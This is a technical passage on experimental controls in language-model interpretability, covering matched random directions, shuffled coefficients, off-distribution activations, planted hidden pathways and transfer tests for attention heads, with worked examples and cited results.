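Most random controls are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosine between an isotropic direction and any fixed direction averages 1/d. With 3,584 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.017, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation by only about 0.17 along a direction that affects a later component. Almost any direction that the model uses should have a larger effect than this control, so a larger effect is weak evidence about the particular concept.

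Isotropic directions also don't reflect how activations normally vary. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions and ten of them account for 90% of the variance. An isotropic direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those ten dimensions, while the difference between two real activations typically has about 90% there. A tested direction that comes from real activations may therefore do better than an isotropic one simply because it lies mostly in the dimensions where activations vary most.

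A variance-matched control addresses this. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations at a site and g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the experimenter can draw

r = Σ^(1/2) g

and rescale r to the realised length of the tested edit. The difference between activations on two unrelated prompts serves the same purpose and needs no covariance matrix.

Some tested directions may have low variance, so high-variance controls would not match them. Gu and colleagues found that the gradients of token logits lay almost entirely outside the leading principal components, and J-lens vectors are averages of such gradients. For a tested direction u of length 1, the experimenter should compute its variance uᵀΣu and keep only random directions with a similar value. Variance matching exposed the problem with the J-lens ablation in Mamba-2 described earlier.

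A control direction taken from real activations may contain the content under test. For the stream-of-consciousness experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore made one version of their control from activations on unrelated text, after removing each activation's 16 strongest J-lens components. Another version used only the half of the SAE features whose J-lens readouts were least concentrated on particular words.

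Isotropic controls are still worth running because they push the activation to values it rarely takes, which can be more disruptive than a natural change, as the experiment on nested brackets showed. But neither kind of random direction can rule out that a related concept would work just as well. A test of that needs another concept from the same category.

### Matching the number, layer and activity of features

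When an edit removes neurons or features, a control can match the edit's size in several ways. Zhou selected 256 neurons that responded to frightening scenes and set them to zero. The model then recognised nine fewer of the 70 frightening images in the test set, a drop of 12.9 percentage points. Recognition of the other three categories changed by 0.5 points on average.

Zhou compared this drop with four kinds of control and drew each 20 times:

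| Control | Rival explanation | Upper end of the 95% range of drops (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 random neurons | Removing this many neurons is enough | 1.4 |
| Random neurons with the same number in each layer | These layers are sensitive | 2.2 |
| Neurons in the same layers with similar average activation | Removing this much activity is enough | 2.2 |
| Neurons selected after shuffling the emotion labels | The selection method finds important neurons whatever the labels | 5.0 |

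For the activation match, Zhou looked for neurons whose mean absolute activation was within 10% of the original's. The shuffled-label control repeated the selection procedure on meaningless labels. It did more damage than the other controls, probably because ranking neurons by unusual responses tends to find influential ones, an effect that a control using only random neurons would have missed.

Matching neurons by activation is an incomplete control. A neuron adds its activation times its output weights to the residual stream, so two equally active neurons can add vectors of very different lengths. Matching the lengths of these vectors would control more closely for the "activation energy" that the edit removes.

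Passing these controls also supports a claim only about the task tested. When Zhou doubled the same 256 neurons or set them to zero in the building task, the share of unsafe buildings flagged changed by only 2.7 points. The neurons helped the model recognise fear in photographs, but the fear direction's effect on building ratings did not depend on them.

### Inactive features and shuffled coefficients

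Features from the same learned basis are a closer control than random directions because the same procedure produced them and the edited features. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) used such controls in seven language models. They trained 256 directions to reconstruct how an activation changes when a sentence's meaning changes, but to respond little when only its wording changes. The method describes each change in meaning as a combination of 32 of these directions.

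In the test, they took the last token's activation in an altered sentence and subtracted those 32 contributions. This should move the model's predictions towards those for the original sentence. They measured progress by

R = 1 − KL(target ‖ edited) / KL(target ‖ unedited)

where the target is the prediction for the original sentence. R is 1 if the edit reproduces the target exactly, 0 if it makes no progress, and negative if it moves the prediction further away. These were the medians over 500 held-out sentence pairs:

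| Edit | Range of medians across the seven models |
|---|---|
| The 32 active directions | 0.074 to 0.290 |
| Inactive directions, matched in length | −0.007 to 0.005 |
| The active directions with shuffled coefficients | −0.013 to 0.008 |

In every model, the inactive directions and the shuffled version both worked less well than the original edit. The effect therefore depended on both the choice of directions and the size of the push along each one.

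Both controls are weaker tests than they seem. Subtracting a good approximation of the difference between two activations makes them more alike, so some progress towards the target is almost guaranteed. The inactive directions are those the method did not need to describe this difference. A harder control would use other directions, such as principal components, that reconstruct the difference equally well. This would test whether the learned directions matter specifically or whether any good approximation works.

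The shuffled control combines two changes, because Ahtesham and Zhong both permuted the coefficients and flipped signs. To first order, the effect of the edit on an outcome is

Σ αᵢ (w · aᵢ)

where αᵢ is the coefficient of direction aᵢ and w is the gradient of the outcome. Random sign flips make this sum zero on average, even if the sizes of the coefficients don't matter at all. Permuting only the sizes and keeping every sign would test whether the model needs the particular amounts.

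Shuffling can also change the length of the edit when the directions overlap. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the edit 2a + b has length 2.72, but 2a − b has length 1.61. The experimenter should therefore rescale each shuffled edit to the original edit's length before comparing the two.

### The same edit in another place

An edit may work because its site is sensitive to disturbance. To test this, the experimenter should save the vector added at the original site and add the same vector at another position or layer. Repeating a coordinate exchange at the new site is unsuitable because the exchange recomputes its size from the activation there and does almost nothing where the source concept is absent.

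Keeping an edit vector's absolute length fixed does not control for its relative strength when activations differ in length. In Zhou's model, the average activation length ranged from about 244 to 391 across three neighbouring layers, so a vector of fixed length is up to 1.6 times as strong relative to the activations at one of these layers as at another. Edits at later sites also have fewer remaining layers in which to act, which could itself explain a smaller effect there.

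Zhou's two-stage system allowed a cleaner comparison. Steering only the first stage, in which the model describes the photographs, gave nearly the full effect. When Zhou steered only the second stage, reusing the unedited descriptions and everything retrieved from them byte for byte, the share of unsafe buildings flagged rose by 2.7 percentage points, or 5.6% of the full effect.

This shows where the edit acts but not how. The effect doesn't seem to come from the fear direction making the model describe worse damage. Adding the direction raised the average severity score by 1.55, but subtracting it also raised the score, by 1.29, while the final ratings moved in the opposite direction.

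Position controls alone provide little evidence about content. For example, the second "John" in Dahiya and Blondin's prompts was an important position regardless of which name was transferred.

In the spider prompt, "legs" is a useful comparison position because it comes before the model has read anything about webs. If adding the saved vector there also produces "6", the result is compatible with a model that uses whichever animal is represented in its activations. But it would show that the edit can work without replacing an intermediate the model has already computed.

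### When the concept already contains the answer

The vector for an intermediate concept may overlap with the vector for its answer. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* considers the example of countries and capitals. Suppose the vector for every capital equals the vector for its country plus a fixed "capital city" vector c. Then

Beijing − Paris = (China + c) − (France + c) = China − France

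Replacing France with China would add the same vector as replacing Paris with Beijing, so the answer could change even if the model never looked up China's capital.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 by swapping either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it worked only by also swapping in the answer, they argue, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda adds that, in the layers between the two depths, swapping the intermediate was considerably more effective than swapping the answer. We wouldn't expect this if the swaps only changed a general "Frenchness" shared by France and Paris.

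The argument has a weakness when the swaps differ in size. A swap is small when the activation contains little of either concept. At an early layer, the model may already represent "spider" but not yet "8". Suppose both difference vectors have length 1, and a tenth of the animal vector points from "8" to "6". If the coordinate difference is 10 for the animals and 0.5 for the numbers, the animal swap pushes towards "6" by 1 and the answer swap by only 0.5. An answer hidden in the intermediate vector could therefore make the intermediate swap take effect at an earlier layer than the answer swap.

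The late layers are more informative, provided that the edit is still large there. An edit that acts through an intermediate should stop working once the model has used the intermediate, whereas an edit that contains a hidden answer should keep working. An arithmetic experiment on Opus 4.5 showed the first pattern. The prompt was (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with intermediate values 21 and 42 and answer 49. For each value, the researchers took the difference between the average activations on prompts with that value and on prompts with a different one, then added this difference at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71 on a scale of 100. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. These vectors did not come from the J-lens, so its definition can't explain the order.

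Another way to detect a hidden answer is to insert the same concept at different steps. On the same sum in Sonnet 4.5, swapping 42 for 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while swapping 21 for 63 did the same for 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the vector for 63 simply contained an answer, it should have favoured the same answer both times. Swapping the first two numbers in the sum, 4 and 17, had essentially no effect.

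In the replication by Nanda and colleagues on Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer directly did better than swapping the intermediate, so the comparison doesn't rule out the hidden-answer explanation for their questions. It also doesn't show that Qwen skips the intermediate step, because an edit that directly promotes the scored word can do better even if the model takes that step.

The experimenter can also test the overlap directly. Let e be the vector that the intermediate swap adds, and let w be a vector of length 1 pointing from the old answer to the new one. The experiment then has two edits:

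- (e · w)w, the part of the swap that points towards the new answer
- e − (e · w)w, everything else.

If (e · w)w alone changes the answer, or if the swap stops working without it, the hidden answer may well explain the swap's effect. If e − (e · w)w works nearly as well as the full swap, the linear overlap with w is not responsible. This conclusion depends on how well w captures the answer, because an imperfect w leaves some of the answer in e − (e · w)w.

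### Splitting a vector and holding a route fixed

A successful edit may contain several kinds of content when the experimenter has named only one. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens part of a concept vector separately from the rest.

They first did this for the task in which the model thinks of an item and names it. The J-lens part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so they rescaled it and the remainder to the same length before the swaps. Swapping the J-lens part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

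Comparing the parts at equal length shows which has more effect per unit of length. But the rescaling made the J-lens part nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder, so an experimenter should also report results at natural lengths to show how much each part contributes in its natural proportion.

For two-step questions, the success rates were 61% for the J-lens part and 28% for the remainder. The study mentions rescaling the parts to equal length only for the naming task. If the parts kept their natural lengths here, the remainder was roughly 2.4 to 3 times as long as the J-lens part, which would make its lower success rate more striking.

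The 28% could mean that the model uses the remainder directly, or that later layers read it and write the concept back into the J-lens directions. To distinguish these routes, Gurnee and colleagues used a clamp:

1. They ran the unedited prompt and recorded the intermediate concept's J-lens coordinates. These covered the vectors in its J-lens part and the one for its name.
2. They ran the prompt again and swapped only the remainder.
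3. During this second run, they kept resetting the recorded coordinates to their unedited values.

The success rate fell from 28% to 6%. In the naming task, the same method reduced the remainder's effect to zero. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on changes in the J-lens coordinates. If the rate had stayed near 28%, the model would have been using the remainder in a way that didn't depend on those changes.

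A clamp is also an edit and needs its own controls. Applying it to the unedited run should change nothing, because it sets each coordinate to the value it already has. Clamping the same number of unrelated J-lens coordinates should leave the 28% success rate mostly unchanged. If it doesn't, the clamp may be undoing part of the swap or blocking more than the suspected route. Passing both checks still doesn't show that the J-lens coordinates are the only route, since 6% of trials still succeeded.

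### A task that should not change

A task control keeps the edit the same and changes what the model is asked to do, whereas the controls so far change the edit. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers about the language on essentially every trial across eight passages, but it did not change the language of the model's continuations.

The swap affected the answers without turning the continuation into French or making it incoherent, which counts against general damage and a broad tendency to write French. But Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap only to the question's tokens, so the model could still identify the language from the unedited passage when continuing the text.

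The similar experiment on line lengths avoided this problem by editing every position, and the swap still didn't change where the model broke its lines. But the J-lens showed almost no numbers during that task, so the swap had little to exchange and the edit may have been very small.

Both experiments would be stronger if they added a saved vector of fixed length at every position and included a positive control for the task whose output the swap left unchanged. For instance, patching in whole activations from a French passage should change the language of the continuation. If even that had no effect, the unchanged continuation would be weak evidence about the smaller swap.

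### A control plan for the spider-to-ant swap

The table below applies these controls to the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The outcomes are the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6", and the top answer. The experimenter saves the vector that the swap adds at each layer and position, so that every control can match that vector's length. A single prompt can't support a general claim, so the same plan should also cover other two-step questions, with the layers and strengths fixed beforehand.

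| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any push of this size changes the answer | Add 99 random directions with similar variance and equal realised length | Several move the outcome as far towards "6" | A related concept might also work |
| Any change of animal weakens "8" | Swap "spider" for another eight-legged animal, such as "scorpion", if its name is one token | The answer moves to "6" | "Ant" may contain some "6" |
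| Any J-lens vectors would work | Exchange two words absent from the activation, such as "violin" and "trumpet", and rescale the edit | The answer moves to "6" | Animal words may have a general effect |
| The directions matter but their signs don't | Subtract the saved vector instead of adding it | "6" gains on "8" | The exact amount may not matter |
| The site is sensitive to any disturbance | Add a random vector at the same site, and the saved vector at "legs" and in later layers | The random vector works as well | The model may also use the concept elsewhere |
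| "Ant" already contains "6" | Add only the part of the swap that points from "8" to "6", then only the rest, and compare animal and number swaps layer by layer | The part pointing to "6" accounts for the effect | The answer direction may be inexact |
| The edit only promotes the word "ant" | Count answers of "ant" separately from answers of "6" | Most changed answers are "ant" | A correct "6" may still come from a hidden answer |
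| Other content in the concept vector does the work | Split vectors for "spider" and "ant" into J-lens parts and remainders, test both at natural and equal lengths, and clamp the J-lens coordinates | The remainder works as well, even under the clamp | There may be additional routes |
| The edit damages the model or affects every answer | Add the saved vector during unrelated questions, and ask which class the web-spinning animal belongs to | Unrelated answers change, or the class stays "arachnid" | Some tasks may resist any edit of this size |

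## Testing whether the edited activation is one the model could produce

A matched control can show that an edit's content matters, but the edit and its control may both create activations that no prompt would produce. Later layers were trained on activations from ordinary runs, so their response to other activations may reveal little about how they normally work. Researchers call an activation divergent, or off-distribution, if it lies outside the set that unedited runs produce at that site.

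### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a disc. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the natural ones fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

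√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

The model produces both of these values, but never together.

If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9.5% of swaps between random pairs land outside it. The problem is much worse when the coordinates are correlated. For example, if the two coordinates are always equal, every swap between activations with different values gives a point the model never produces.

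Swapping coordinates between activations in a set is guaranteed to give another activation in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex sets with this property are boxes whose sides are parallel to the edited axes. A square turned by 45 degrees lacks the property, so whether a swap stays in the set depends on the basis. Some non-convex sets, such as a grid of isolated points, also have the property. The proof considers swaps of every possible subset of coordinates, so a particular swap may stay in the set even when others do not.

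Adding a vector can cause the same problem if natural activations lie along a curve. On a ring of radius r, the point halfway between (r, 0) and (0, r) is inside the ring, 0.71r from the centre. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the aim was to move a language model's predicted distribution of numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 without changing its spread. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 moved the mean but made the distribution much too wide. Moving the activation along the curve of natural activations preserved the spread. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise found that steering along the set of natural activations gave outputs more like those of unedited runs than steering in a straight line did.

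### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three kinds of edit:

- adding a difference of means in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions in the same model
- interchange along trained directions, using the setup from Wu and colleagues' Alpaca study.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. In all three cases, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Even so, such edits often produce the expected behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that the measurements show only that divergence is common, not that the methods or the conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

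### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and v changes nothing after the multiplication, however unusual h + v is. Nonlinear steps can also ignore a change. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 5 by 1 has no effect, even if the model never produces 1 alongside the activation's other values.

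Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Adding a vector that W maps to zero doesn't change W's output, but it can change the individual products of weights and activations that sum to that output, so it could mislead someone studying single weights.

Harmful divergence can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. The subspace illusion is one example. Grant and colleagues construct another with a small network that has three hidden units:

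u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Their averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B activations gives the last two rows:

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
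|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. In case 1, the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. In case 2, it comes from u₁, which the network also uses for a natural member of A. The edited activation is unnatural in both cases, but only the edit in case 1 depends on a hidden pathway.

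Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest point among the weighted averages of natural A activations. In case 1, the answer then returns to B, which they interpret as confirming that divergence caused the change. But this procedure moves both edited activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so it would also reject case 2. The average of two A activations is not an A activation in this network. Setting u₃ to zero is a better test here, because it removes the effect in case 1 and leaves case 2 unchanged.

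The second kind of harm is a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a context value v₄, which comes from elsewhere in the network. After the edit in case 1, A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. C scores v₄ − 0.5, so the answer becomes C once v₄ exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, the answer becomes C only when v₄ exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tests only contexts with a low v₄ will see the expected answer and miss this change.

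An edit can also succeed in the wrong way when each value stays within its normal range. In another of their examples, a network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. This matches the source output exactly, although h₂ has no net effect in any natural run. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

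### Keeping trained edits closer to natural activations

When an experimenter trains the directions for an interchange, the training loss can include a penalty for divergence. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, from earlier work by Grant. For each swap, they work out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards. They then average natural activations that have those values, which gives a target vector t. If ĥ is the edited activation, the penalty is

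½|ĥ − t|² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

They multiply this term by a weight ε and add it to the usual DAS loss. In the Alpaca setup, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance while accuracy stayed about the same.

They also tried a version of the penalty that covers only the coordinates the algorithm's variables occupy, using synthetic data with ten classes. The distance was 0.007 after training on this penalty alone and 0.032 after training on behaviour alone, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The directions trained with the penalty also worked better on a new group of classes with different spacing. Across runs, divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

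The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, which Grant and colleagues had to generate specially for Alpaca. The average of natural activations may not itself be natural, as in the case of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The penalty also treats harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say the method "only reduces the risk surface".

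### Why distance at the edited site is a weak test

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance measures can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway unit computes

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. They set b just above the largest value of u · x on any of their prompts, so the unit is silent until an edit pushes x further. Turning the units off after a successful edit reveals whether the edit depended on them.

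Liu and Chen measured how well each distance separated successful edits that needed a planted pathway from genuine successes, which did not. They used AUROC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local pattern of natural activations scored below chance, at 0.21 to 0.46. Edits that worked through a planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, while genuine successes often need larger changes.

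Their alternative is to check activations in later layers. For every later MLP neuron at the final position, they record the activation range that covers 99.8% of natural runs with the same answer. They then repeat the edited run, keeping each neuron within its range, and measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears. In Grant and colleagues' network, this constraint would remove the effect in case 1 but not in case 2.

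This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, partly because it is designed to detect that. The harder cases spread the pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one in its normal range, so only the combination was unnatural. In these cases, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving each layer's activation towards the local natural pattern before clamping raised the score to 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but only to 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

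Trained directions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. These pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later MLPs reduced the share of such successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes used the planted pathways even with the penalty.

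The planted pathways don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred it from the main directions. In one such setup, on a subject–verb agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes failed the check. Liu and Chen treat these as only candidate cases of such pathways, because clamping can also trigger compensation in later layers. The low rate for standard edits is reassuring only about out-of-range pathways, since the same check caught 80–94% of the out-of-range cases in the planted models but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones.

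### A practical procedure

The experimenter can compare edited activations with natural ones as follows:

1. Collect activations at the same layer and position from unedited prompts of the same form. For a swap of "spider" for "ant", these should include questions whose unstated animal is an ant. Set some aside to measure how much natural activations differ from each other.
2. Compare the lengths of the edited activations with the natural range. Some swaps change the length by construction.
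3. Subtract the mean natural activation from everything, then compute cosine similarities.
4. Compare each edited activation's distance to its nearest natural neighbours with the same distance for the activations set aside. Leave the base run out of the neighbours, because a small edit always lies close to the activation it started from.
5. Repeat these measurements in later layers, look for neurons outside their natural range, and measure how much of the effect survives when those neurons are clamped.
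6. Apply every step to the matched controls too.

Thresholds should come from the natural runs. About 10% of natural activations fall outside a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it is not concerning if a similar share of edited ones do too.

A fixed threshold for flagging unnatural activations can be badly wrong. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean is above 2. This distance measures each direction of variation in its own standard deviations. If activations follow a normal distribution with 3,584 dimensions, their typical distance from the mean is √3,584 ≈ 60, so the rule would flag practically every natural activation. The library then labels a flagged edit harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, so almost any successful edit would be labeled harmful.

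### The verbal-confidence case

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* includes a useful example of such checks. Gemma 3 27B reads a question and its own earlier answer, then rates its confidence. The researchers corrupted the answer by replacing its token embeddings with averages from other trials. They then restored the original activation at a single position, either the newline directly after the answer or the token after that. At layer 25, the results were:

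| | Newline after the answer | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between original and corrupted activation | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ratio of their lengths | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Natural range of the length ratio | 0.90–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Recovery of confidence | 24.3% | −1.4% |

The drift was similar at the two positions but the effects were very different, which is evidence against the idea that any change of this size would restore confidence. The cosines and length ratios imply that the restored activation differed from the corrupted one by about 7% of its length at the newline and 5% at the next token. The difference between 7% and 5% seems too small to explain the gap in recovery.

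The high cosine similarities are weak evidence that the model could produce the edited activations, because natural activations from different questions already have cosines of about 0.998 or more with each other, whether the model's confidence is high or low. Natural activations must share a large common component, so raw cosine similarity is insensitive to the content under study. This is why the procedure subtracts the mean first.

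At the higher of the study's two main steering strengths, the lengths were well within the natural range but the cosines were outside it, although the study reports that all of its steering edits stayed well within the range. The cosines were 0.992 to 0.995, while the natural 5th percentile was 0.997 or 0.998. At the newline, this meant an angle of about 7 degrees, compared with a natural limit of under 4. At the lower strength, the cosines were within the range and steering at the newline still changed the model's confidence, so the main finding doesn't depend on the stronger edit.

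A swap experiment in the same study is better evidence against general disruption. The researchers replaced the newline activation with one from another trial, where the model's confidence was either similar or opposite. Both kinds of replacement came from real runs but did not belong to the new prompt. Opposite-confidence replacements shifted the rating towards their own confidence level, and this shift was larger than the disruption caused by similar-confidence replacements.

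### Interpreting a pass or a failure

An edit can pass every check at its site and still create a state the model never reaches. Whole-state patching always inserts a natural activation, but it places it among activations from a different prompt. For example, an activation from a question about ants may be ordinary on its own, but the model would not produce it when the earlier tokens describe an animal that spins webs. An averaged activation can also pass the checks. In the confidence study, replacing the newline activation with an average over high- and low-confidence trials gave a cosine of 0.999 and a length ratio of 0.995, but the researchers argue that such an average does not represent medium confidence.

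Checks in later layers have similar gaps. Each neuron can stay within its usual range even when the combination of values is new, and a side effect may appear only in contexts the experimenter hasn't tried. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting any divergence that affects later computation and testing the edit in varied contexts.

Failing a check doesn't refute a claim either. The unusual part of the activation may have no effect, or an unnatural edit may still work through a normal component, as in case 2 of the small network. The reference prompts may also be too few to represent all the activations the model can produce. If the claim is only that adding a vector controls the model's behaviour, divergence may not matter.

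If an edit pushes the activation outside the natural range, an experimenter can lower the edit's strength until the activation returns to that range and see whether the effect remains. The experimenter can also isolate the part of the activation that lies outside the local natural pattern and add only that part to other natural activations. If this changes the answer too, the divergence may have caused the original effect. Grant and colleagues propose a version of this test, but its score among successful edits ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 in Liu and Chen's benchmark, so clamping later neurons is usually the better follow-up.

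## From a controlled effect to a claim about how the model works

If the swap of "spider" for "ant" passes every control, the experimenter can say that the swapped content changed the answer on the tested prompts. Such experiments are usually motivated by the broader claim that the model represents the animal in these coordinates and uses that representation to compute the number of legs. If that claim is right, the same coordinates should have the same function on other prompts, and editing them should not change other information. The experimenter also has to consider whether a different account of the computation would predict the same results.

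### Heads that pass the usual checks but fail to transfer

Researchers often conclude that a component holds some information if removing the component damages the behaviour, a probe can read the information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. In 2026, researchers tested whether attention heads that pass all three checks can also carry the information into another prompt. They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and prompts from five families of one-step tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers (as odd or prime, for example), ordering dates, and adding or subtracting times.

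To test necessity, they set heads to zero and measured the drop in the right answer's log probability. They called a set of heads selective if zeroing it caused a larger drop on its own task family than on any other. With factual questions included as a sixth family, the top five heads were selective in 13 of 18 combinations of model and family. To test for linear encoding, they assigned each activation to the class with the nearest average activation. For one Llama head, this method correctly identified whether a question was about odd, even, prime or composite numbers 92% of the time.

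The recovery check zeroed a head's output at every position, then restored the original output at some positions to find which were enough to repair the damage. For one Qwen head used in arithmetic, restoring the prompt positions repaired 2% of the damage and restoring the answer positions repaired all of it, so this head apparently helps produce the answer. Other heads showed the reverse pattern, which makes them better candidates for storing what the prompt asks for.

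The transfer test used pairs of prompts with the same candidate numbers, one asking for the largest and the other for the smallest. If a head stores which of the two was requested, copying its activation from the "largest" prompt into the "smallest" one should make the model favour the largest number. For comparison, the researchers also copied the activation from a prompt that requested the same computation in a different form, and from one that had the same answer but required a different computation.

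| Model and task | Heads copied | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparing numbers | 1 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Llama, classifying numbers | 1 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, ordering dates | 5 | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 5 | 83% | +0.09 |
| Qwen, adding or subtracting times | 1 | 82% | +1.21 |

In the control for the Qwen result, copying from prompts that requested the same computation raised the corresponding log probability by 1.34, so the apparently successful transfer seems to have carried over general context. Eight heads or sets of heads passed all three checks and had their effect at the prompt positions, but all eight failed the transfer test. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and one-step task family.

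A few directions in another Qwen head, which the researchers had not found through ablation, came closest to succeeding. Adding the content of these directions to a later layer raised the source answer's log probability by 0.22. But it changed no answers on prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and the same-answer control sometimes moved the output about as much.

These failures are evidence against the claim that the output of one head, or of five, determines which computation the rest of the model performs. The heads may still be important, since removing them did damage. A transferable state may also exist. The edited prompt still contains the word "smallest", and every component outside the copied heads still processes it. The request could be spread across many heads, or the model could store it in MLP outputs or directions in the residual stream.

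The positive controls leave some doubt about what the test can detect. The test recovered known function vectors, but only in prompts that left the task open, where the added vector had nothing to override. In small models trained for the purpose, it found a state that could override the prompt in one of three training runs. A useful next step would be to widen the edit gradually, from one head to several, then to the residual stream at a few positions, and finally to a whole layer. The last edit has to produce the source prompt's answer, so the series would show how much of the state must be transferred to produce that answer.

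An ablation can also affect far more than the task used to find the component. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026) ranks attention heads by their role in extracting facts from company filings, then removes the top heads for one task and measures accuracy on eight tasks. Within each model, the damage spread widely to other tasks. The amount of damage from removing one task's heads was weakly correlated across models (R² of 0.02 to 0.15), but the sets of tasks that collapsed partly overlapped. Some tasks may simply be fragile, in which case a large drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what the removed heads do.

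### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing whether an edit isolates one attribute of an entity. Suppose the base prompt is about Paris, the source prompt is about Tokyo, and the experimenter swaps the coordinates that supposedly encode the continent. If the edit isolates that attribute, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

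The benchmark has one score for each requirement. Cause is the share of edits that give the target attribute its source value. Iso is the share that leave another attribute at its base value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One test uses entities that were absent from training, and the other uses new prompt templates. These are some of the overall scores for Llama2-7B:

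| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected raw dimensions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

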